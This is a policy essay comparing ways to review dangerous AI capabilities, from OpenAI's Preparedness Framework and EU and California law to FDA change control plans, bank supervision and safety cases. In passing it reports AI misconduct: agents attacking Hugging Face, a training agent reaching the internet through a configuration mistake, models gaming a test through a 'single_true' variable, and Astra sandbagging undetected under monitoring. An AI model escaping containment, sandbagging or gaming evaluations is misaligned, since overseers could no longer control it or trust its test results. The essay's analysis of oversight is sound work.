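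In the accidents of 2026, neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that the models were online, though both know far more about testing models than an ethics board does. Anthropic later wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A board member with no technical training could have asked who had checked the connection and insisted on seeing the result. The board would not have known how to fix the problem, but it would have had no deadline to meet or model to release.

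Delay is the more serious objection. The biology review body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. An AI company may run many thousands of tests and train several new versions of a model in that time. If each test needed separate approval, developers would probably run fewer tests and know less about their models at release.

A board could avoid much of this delay by approving a standard procedure for dangerous tests and reviewing them again only when the procedure or the model changed substantially. Stanford's panel likewise reviewed projects rather than individual experiments. Companies have also had delays without outside review. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and later paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

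Giving boards too much power over research results is also risky. Capability tests are themselves research, and attackers could learn from them. If a cautious board could reject a study because of how others might use its findings, it might block a test that would have shown a model to be dangerous. The biology policy reduces this risk by naming the outcomes that reviewers should worry about, and an AI board would need a similar list of dangerous capabilities.

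## What do reviews built around capabilities do differently?

Several AI companies work from lists of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published a policy based on one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Reviewers under these policies start with a harm rather than a product. They work out what abilities a model would need to help cause the harm, test for them, and compare the results with thresholds the company chose beforehand. If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards, limits the release or delays it, even if the model has no defect and nobody meant it to have the ability.

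OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI can't deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

### From a harm to a score

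OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. One harm it had to consider was a novice using the model to make a known biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such a person would mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that helps scientists work out why an experiment has failed. So OpenAI tested how well Astra could answer questions about laboratory problems, and based the thresholds on how well experts did.

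| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Because of its safeguards, a model may refuse questions it could answer, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct in the last column. Astra's 63% on the 60-question test of unwritten knowledge equals 38 correct answers. Adding the 16 questions it refused or only partly answered raises the total to 54, or 90%. Without this adjustment, Astra would have been above the threshold in two tests instead of three.

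The adjustment probably overstates what Astra knows, since it may have refused some questions it would have got wrong. But a reviewer looking for dangerous abilities should prefer overestimating them to underestimating them. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, while noting that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative.

For Critical, OpenAI asked whether Astra could help an expert create a new kind of threat. It was much less sure where to set the thresholds for these tests, and chose most of them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, Astra had to predict how well three bat coronaviruses would enter cells, using unpublished laboratory results for receptors from 35 mammals. OpenAI also ran this test on a "helpful only" version. The better of the two scores was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Astra stayed below the threshold in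 all four Critical tests.

### The first Critical model

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser test in which Mythos Preview fully succeeded about half the time. OpenAI suspected that some of the test's old vulnerabilities had been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. On it, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

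OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a goal, the source code of some widely used software and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of a browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, Astra had also developed an attack that turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into much greater control.

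Irregular, the outside company that had built the misconfigured Anthropic tests, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The definition of Critical doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". A company that wanted to avoid the label could have pointed to Irregular's results and argued that one browser and one operating system weren't enough. OpenAI took the stricter view, although it meant more delay and expense.

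OpenAI had begun to act before it was sure that a model had reached Critical capability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said that the largest planned run was still on hold. This was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, so the framework only partly explains these pauses.

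The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical and argued that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company added filters and monitoring to catch what the model didn't refuse, and at first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers.

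The framework did not require anyone outside OpenAI to approve any of this. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

### What governments have added

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the company learns that it will. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

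Signatories define their own levels of acceptable risk. They send the Commission's AI Office a model report, which explains how they tested the model and why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report at least every six months. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases.

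The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. But the AI Office doesn't approve models before release.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, with a cutoff of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

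California officials do not test the model or approve its release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Because the state can enforce what a company puts in its framework, the company has a reason to commit to less.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about these legal duties, relies on the laws' compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework doesn't use them, so OpenAI can apply it to a dangerous model that is too small for either law to cover.

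The US federal government has taken a less formal approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice, based on two events that month. The Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

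OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, not Critical, so its own policy allowed a release with suitable safeguards. Officials evidently wanted more caution, but outsiders can't tell what standard they applied. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

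| Review | Trigger | Who tests | Who decides | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Signs of a High or Critical capability | OpenAI and some outside testers | OpenAI's leaders | More safeguards, limited release or delay |
| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer, but the AI Office can step in | More safeguards, restriction or withdrawal |
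| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer's published framework promises |
| US voluntary framework | A leading model nearing release | The government, if the developer gives access | Formally the developer, under pressure from officials | No published rule; GPT-5.6 had a limited first release |

Officials should publish the standard they judge models against, even if they keep the tests and detailed reports secret. A published test could end up in training data, and a detailed report could help attackers. But OpenAI published its definition of Critical years before a model met it, and the definition is no use to anyone planning an attack. A company that doesn't know the government's threshold can't test against it before asking for a review, and has little basis for disputing the result. Waiting for Congress could leave several generations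 of models without any government review, but that doesn't justify hiding the standard either. If officials can effectively block a release, Congress should decide when they may do so and how a company can appeal.

### What the tests can miss

When a review built around capabilities misses something, the failure is harder to see than in a review that never covers capability, because the company can point to a test result. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, since better elicitation might get more from the model. A customer with a year to experiment has many more chances to find a better elicitation method than a tester with a few weeks.

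A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when the company pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that Astra hid abilities on its own. Testers also make mistakes that can inflate scores. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, the models weren't supposed to know that each question had exactly one right answer, but some early versions worked this out from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true".

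Even a perfect test depends on someone choosing a sensible threshold. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview than its policy required, but another company might do only the minimum. Companies can also change their rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements, under some conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. The revision may well make the framework stricter, since OpenAI announced it after a serious accident, but the company will decide what changes.

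Compute triggers have a different weakness. The exploit-writing model is above the European threshold but below California's. Suppose the company trains a smaller model, with 30 billion active parameters, on the same 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about half the European threshold. If the company then tuned the smaller model on the larger one's exploits, it could have a very capable hacking tool that neither law automatically covers. The Commission could still designate the model, but would first need a reason to look at it.

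### Reviewing a model before release

A review tied to release can miss a model that causes harm while it is still inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Even a very strict release review would not have covered that model.

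Internal use of a model can also reveal problems that tests don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that appeared only when staff began using a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after improving the model and its monitoring.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now handles its most capable models during research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

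During research, OpenAI mostly relies on containment. It considers alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) too immature to prevent harm by itself. It trains its leading models without live internet access, has other models try to break out of the sealed environment, and monitors everything the research models do.

These precautions didn't fully work on 20 September, when an agent in training used a configuration mistake to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that after its most urgent alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If this was one of those alerts, they took far too long. The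 company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That removes one source of delay, but someone still has to give the order.

The next review comes before employees use the model for ordinary work, when it can access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Testers check whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions and whether monitors would notice. A model that writes out a plan to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing out its plan. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

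For public release, the company adds tests, looks again at alerts from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

The reviews before internal use mainly cover how a model behaves and whether staff can control it. They still rely on capability tests, because the containment a model needs depends on what it could do if it got out. Astra's possible Critical rating, for instance, led OpenAI to monitor every use of the model with tools, not just training and testing.

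Outsiders have little say at this stage. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European code covers risks throughout development. But neither requires an official to approve a model before a company's own staff use it. OpenAI has proposed going further with safety cases, structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue.

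### Letting outsiders check

Outside evaluators can correct some of a company's mistakes if they have enough time and access, which they often don't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research, a testing organization, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can often only send the model requests and read its answers. If the model's safeguards are on, they may conclude that it lacks an ability it is merely refusing to use.

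The European code asks for "appropriate" access for evaluators without saying exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they learn from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read answers | Very little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | A substantial amount | A large improvement in capability |
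| AL3 | Examine the model fully and retrain it | Almost everything relevant | A major leap, or a release that depends on the result |

The access level matters a great deal when a model's weights might leak or its developer plans to publish them. An evaluator with AL1 access might learn only how well the model's refusals work, while one with AL3 access could retrain the model to remove them and find out what a thief or later user could do with it.

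Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator could leak trade secrets or, in an extreme case, use a version of the model without safeguards to attack someone. Outside testers can also cause accidents without bad intent, as Irregular's configuration mistake showed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies let evaluators work through a controlled connection without handing over the weights, give them temporary accounts, or have them work in secure rooms at the company. Some technical tools for protecting secrets during a test are still too slow or awkward for large models.

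Outside testing also takes up employees' time and can delay a release, especially if evaluators get 20 business days or more. Charnock and colleagues think common standards and a dedicated contact person could reduce the burden. That seems right for large developers, which can afford a few extra staff. The delay is the stronger objection, but a company could shorten it by giving evaluators an early version of the model and having them repeat the most important tests on the final one.

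*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its protection of the weights and how its managers make safety decisions, as well as test results. Such an auditor might have asked why OpenAI's research agents could communicate with one another, which no test of a finished product would reveal.

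They define four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for leading models generally. They say the most advanced companies should soon reach AAL-2, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels. An audit's conclusions would also lapse when their main assumptions stopped being true, so an old approval wouldn't carry over to a changed model.

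Auditor capture may be the hardest problem to solve. An auditor that depends on a company for money or access has a reason not to upset it, and a company can choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing financial ties, setting waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and finding funding for auditors that doesn't depend on the company under review. They also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposals would also make those organizations easier to hold to account.

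Three such organizations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, are taking part in a pilot at OpenAI along with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). As long as evaluators have no legal right to access, a company can restrict it whenever their work becomes inconvenient.

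## Where has extending an old process worked, and why?

Some older regulators have the legal access that outside AI evaluators lack. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market until its maker supplies evidence, and bank supervisors can examine a bank's records and question its staff. Both have had to fit AI into reviews designed for simpler products. The FDA has the better record so far, largely because each product it reviews is meant for a narrow use.

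### Approving changes in advance

A company that significantly changes a medical device after it goes on sale normally has to apply to the FDA again. This is a heavy burden for AI software, which developers often want to retrain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan as a solution in 2019, and Congress authorized it in 2022. In its original application, the company describes the changes it expects to make. If the FDA agrees, the company can make them later without applying again.

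*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains what goes into a plan. The company describes a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It writes a protocol that covers the data it will use, what would prompt retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how it will tell users. The test data must be separate from the training data and come from several sites. The company also assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

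The changes must normally stay within the device's intended use. If a change fails its tests and the company can't resolve the problem, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. A company that departs from the plan without permission risks having its product seized.

The company IMVARIA used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, but reverts to the first version's method if the lung capacity measurement is missing. Under the plan, IMVARIA had to show that any drop in performance was less than ten percentage points, both for detecting the disease and for ruling it out.

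Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 37 of the 83 and the old one 34:

37/83 − 34/83 = 44.6% − 41.0% = 3.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed. It also passed the test for ruling out the disease, where it did 1.4 points better.

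This is good evidence that the update didn't make Fibresolve much worse, but not that it made it better, since three extra patients could easily be chance. The researchers, some of whom work for IMVARIA, reused the patients from the study behind the original approval. That makes the comparison fair, but if a company tried many versions on the same patients, one might eventually pass by luck.

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is closer to the AI products that worry people. UpDoc's maker calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients interact directly with a large language model, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Patients can report their blood sugar by voice or chat and receive an insulin dose. A fixed calculation sets the dose, based on a treatment plan their doctor entered. If a patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them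 to seek medical attention.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists changes UpDoc's maker may make, such as adding languages, insulin products and new ways to enter data. After each change, the software must pass every automated test and still calculate doses by fixed rules. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) wrote that the maker must apply again if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety. The summary mentions six categories of change but lists only five, and replacing the language model is not among them.

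UpDoc's dosing is easy to test because it follows fixed rules. A tester can enter a treatment plan and a blood sugar reading, then check UpDoc's dose against one worked out by hand. The conversation is harder to judge. The FDA cleared UpDoc by comparing it with an older insulin calculator, and the clearance summary describes usability studies and software tests but no clinical studies. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorizations of AI devices up to June 2026, 96.2% of them through this kind of comparison.

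Few companies use change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. For 28% of the plans, public documents omitted at least one element the FDA recommends, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorized in 2024, so the rate seems to depend on which devices researchers include.

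Neither count shows whether the plans have made patients safer. The FDA's database of harmful events may not show this either, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI. The EU's AI Act also lets companies describe changes in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail they must give.

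### Bank models with more than one job

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the models that banks use to make decisions. The guidance is known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to have people other than a model's builders check its reasoning, compare its predictions with what later happened and keep monitoring it.

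The guidance also covered models that banks bought from vendors, even if the vendor kept the formula secret. A bank that bought a credit score could test it on its own past loans by checking whether borrowers with low scores had defaulted more often. No equivalent test covers a general-purpose model as a whole, because the same model might summarize a contract, answer a customer and write code, and each task needs its own test. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, April 2026) described banks racing to understand the risks of these multi-purpose tools.

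Four days after Xiao's article appeared, federal supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents but covers other kinds of AI, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and its handbook chapter on model risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

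The new guidance is also weak where it does apply. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency involved, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." Stanley (2026) wrote in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators thought the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance, but that banks still had to face its risks.

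Supervisors later took a different approach to general-purpose models. In September, an association of state regulators published questions and risk tiers that examiners can use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examining how banks use AI in their ordinary business. The framework begins with each system's purpose and permitted use, then covers topics including human control, vendors, testing and monitoring.

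This is a sensible way to handle models bought from outside developers. A bank can limit an assistant to questions about accounts and test how well it answers them, without knowing everything the model can do. But the bank may not be able to stop the developer from changing the model, and the examiner has little reason to ask what the model does for people who aren't the bank's customers. The framework is only a month old, so it is too early to know how well examiners apply it.

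Examiners may also find it harder to act on what they learn. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

### Arguing that something is safe enough

OpenAI has proposed using safety cases, a method that comes from older and more dangerous industries. British regulators require a safety case for nuclear plants, and they extended the method to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to explain what could go wrong on its own platform and why its precautions are enough, not just show that it has followed a list of rules. It also has to revise the explanation when the platform changes substantially.

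The author of a safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose the company with the exploit-writing model claims that selling access won't lead to serious attacks. The simplest argument would be that the model can't write useful exploits, but the company's own tests show that it can. So the company has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop attackers. It might claim that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and that monitors catch 90% of those that get through. If the two fail independently, the chance that a dangerous request gets past both is

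0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. But an attacker may disguise a request in a way that fools both. In the worst case, the monitors miss everything that the filter misses and the chance is one in a hundred, ten times higher. A good reviewer would therefore ask for evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons, and the company would have to test them together.

Calculations like this work better for machinery than for AI. Engineers can measure how often a pump breaks down because its parts wear out more or less at random. Khlaaf points out that software failures follow from the design rather than from chance, and that this difficulty is even greater with AI. An attacker can also search for the one request in a hundred that works and then use it repeatedly. Khlaaf still considers safety cases useful for examining how the parts of a complex system interact.

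A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that wants to release a model is similarly tempted to assume the model is safe, so its safety case needs a reviewer who is willing and able to reject it.

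### The defence study

Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI project through the Defense Department's software rules. The AI project combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend military targets to a human operator. The conventional project is a flight planner that uses fixed rules to find fuel-efficient routes. The researchers looked at five problems a project team would face during planning.

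For each problem, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance. The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. It was less complete for the targeting system:

| Problem | Guidance for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and the right to use it | Partial | No standards for labelling data or recording its origin |
| Testing | Explicit | The details are in separate AI guidance that a team has to find |
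| Security and tracing | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and weights |
| Maintenance | Partial | No clear point at which worse performance leads to retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required check that operators can override the system |

One of the two researchers, who has experience of defence purchasing, made these judgements alone, so another reader might have rated some rules differently. But the gaps are specific enough for officials to check against the rules.

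The department had written a lot about responsible AI, but much of it was not in the documents that project teams must complete. A team that already knew models can get worse over time could ask the contractor to watch for this, but other teams might never think to ask. Lugo and Davis therefore recommend a special route for AI inside the existing pathway, with its own required documents and reviews. This would probably help with the problems they studied, but their targeting system has one stated purpose, and they did not ask how a buyer would discover capabilities nobody had requested.

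### What extension needs

These cases suggest five conditions for extending a review to an AI capability. First, the review has to cover the place where the harm arises. The FDA examines the dose that UpDoc gives a patient, but a bank examiner wouldn't normally see an attack that someone planned with the same model the bank uses, through another account. Second, reviewers need a test for the capability, or a way to get one. IMVARIA could count correct diagnoses, but bank supervisors had no single test for a model with thousands of uses.

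Reviewers need timely authority over whoever can fix the problem. The FDA has authority over device makers before a sale, but bank supervisors have authority over the bank, which may have little influence on the developer. Reviewers also need staff who can tell whether a test result is believable. Finally, the review has to reopen when the product changes. A change control plan provides for this, but the defence rules left it unclear.

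| Condition | Software security | Export control | EU product safety | Research ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks where the harm arises | Mostly harm to the product and its users | Only harm connected with foreign access | Only harm from the intended purpose or foreseeable misuse | Only harm to participants |
| Has or can get a test | Yes, if the red team adds one | Yes, from government testers, but officials have published no standard | For stated uses, though standards are late | Rarely |
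| Has authority in time | Yes, but the company reviews itself | Yes, until the weights are public | Yes, for high-risk products | Over a study, but seldom over a company |
| Has the staff | Often for exploits, less often for biology | Only with help from other agencies | In its own sector | Rarely for AI |
| Reopens after a change | Usually, when engineers change the software | At any time by letter, more slowly by rule | After a substantial modification of a high-risk system | When researchers change the study |

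No review process in the table meets all five conditions for every capability. A company's security review comes fairly close for exploits, because its own staff could run the missing test. Ethics review is furthest from meeting them, since a board would need a new subject, new tests and new members.

### Exploits, insulin and proteins

The exploit-writing model doesn't fit any one process. The company's security team has the skill and sees the model before release, but a manager who wants to launch can overrule the team. Export officials can overrule the company, as they did in June 2026, but they haven't published what level of ability would lead them to act. The hospital's regulator can tell the hospital to repair its software, but has no authority over the model's developer. All three could do something useful without anyone deciding whether the model is ready for release.

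Insulin dosing in a medical product meets all five conditions. The harm arises in the product, testers can calculate the right dose, and the FDA can act before sale. The FDA also has staff who know about diabetes, and the change control plan determines which updates need another review. The conversational part of UpDoc meets the testing condition less well, because people can describe a symptom in countless ways.

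A patient can also ask a general assistant how much insulin to take. If the developer doesn't market the assistant for medical use, the FDA probably won't review it as a device, because American device law also depends largely on intended use. The patient might get the same advice as from UpDoc, but without the fixed calculation or the lock. The FDA has extended its process to cover a product that gives dosing advice, but the process still doesn't cover every model that can give it.

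Protein design falls between these two. A tool that a university builds to design proteins for new medicines might also be able to design a toxin. Testers could make and test some of the harmless designs in a laboratory, but testing the dangerous ones directly would mean making toxins. The federal biology policy of July 2026 covers some laboratories that make dangerous agents but exempts most design work on a computer.

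Companies that sell synthetic DNA may be a better place to extend a review, because they already handle the orders and can refuse dangerous ones. Making a designed protein usually requires DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories order this DNA rather than make it themselves. Sellers can compare orders with known dangerous sequences, but covering newly designed proteins would require large changes. A new toxin may not closely resemble any known dangerous sequence, so screeners also need ways to predict what an unfamiliar protein would do, and must update them as design tools improve. Screening would also have to be compulsory, or an attacker could choose a seller that doesn't do it.

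### Extend or build?

People who want to extend old processes and people who want new ones often have different products in mind. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is thinking of banks when he argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. Khlaaf likewise prefers to assess each use separately, and notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose.

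*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out the legal case for requiring government approval before a company trains one of the most capable general-purpose models, publishes its weights or offers it through an API. Its examples are the regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so the two sides also disagree about how much is at stake.

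An agency's existing authority is a strong argument for extending its process when the product clearly falls within that authority. Nobody doubted that the FDA could review an insulin calculator. But even the FDA sought legislation for change control plans, and the June export order relied on disputed readings of older law. Mark and Scher accept that a new approval system would also need legislation, because American courts expect Congress to authorize major policies clearly. Extending an existing process to UpDoc therefore requires no new law, but extending one to the exploit-writing model may still need one.

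The best reason to keep the FDA, bank supervisors and Europe's product regulators involved is that they know their sectors. That knowledge doesn't help them assess exploits. A diabetes expert at the FDA, for example, is no better than anyone else at judging whether a model can break into a browser.

Extending old processes has been slower than its supporters suggest. The FDA took more than five years to turn its 2019 proposal into final guidance. Bank supervisors kept the same guidance for 15 years and then left generative AI out of its replacement. Old agencies are quick mainly once the rules exist, as when IMVARIA updated Fibresolve without a new application. A new agency would probably be no faster at first, and Mark and Scher themselves warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

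With an old process, companies can also learn from past court decisions what regulators may do. This helps in medicine and banking, but less in export control, where the courts have never settled how far the government can restrict software. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to share an encryption program. A federal district court treated the program as protected speech, but Mark and Scher note that the case left no binding precedent. They think the US Constitution's protection of free speech probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A court could disagree, whether an old agency or a new one imposed the restriction.

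The case for a new body is strongest when harm crosses sectors. An intruder can use one model against a hospital, a bank and a power company. Each victim's regulator can demand better defences, but none has power over the model's developer. The case is weaker for insulin dosing, because the FDA already supervises both the product and its maker.

Supporters of a new agency also want models reviewed before release. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created its aviation agency in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and argue that waiting for a comparable AI disaster may be too late. That is a good reason to review models before release, but not necessarily to create a new agency. The FDA already reviews medical devices before sale, and Congress could give an existing agency similar power over models, though it would still have to learn how to test them.

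The most practical argument for pooling model testing is expertise. Dozens of state banking agencies can't each hire people who know how to find a model's hidden abilities, and they would waste money testing the same model separately. One specialist team could test it and share the results with them and with health and energy regulators. The team could report how well a model writes exploits and still leave bank examiners to decide what precautions a bank needs. But if every regulator relied on the same team, a mistake in its tests would affect all of them.
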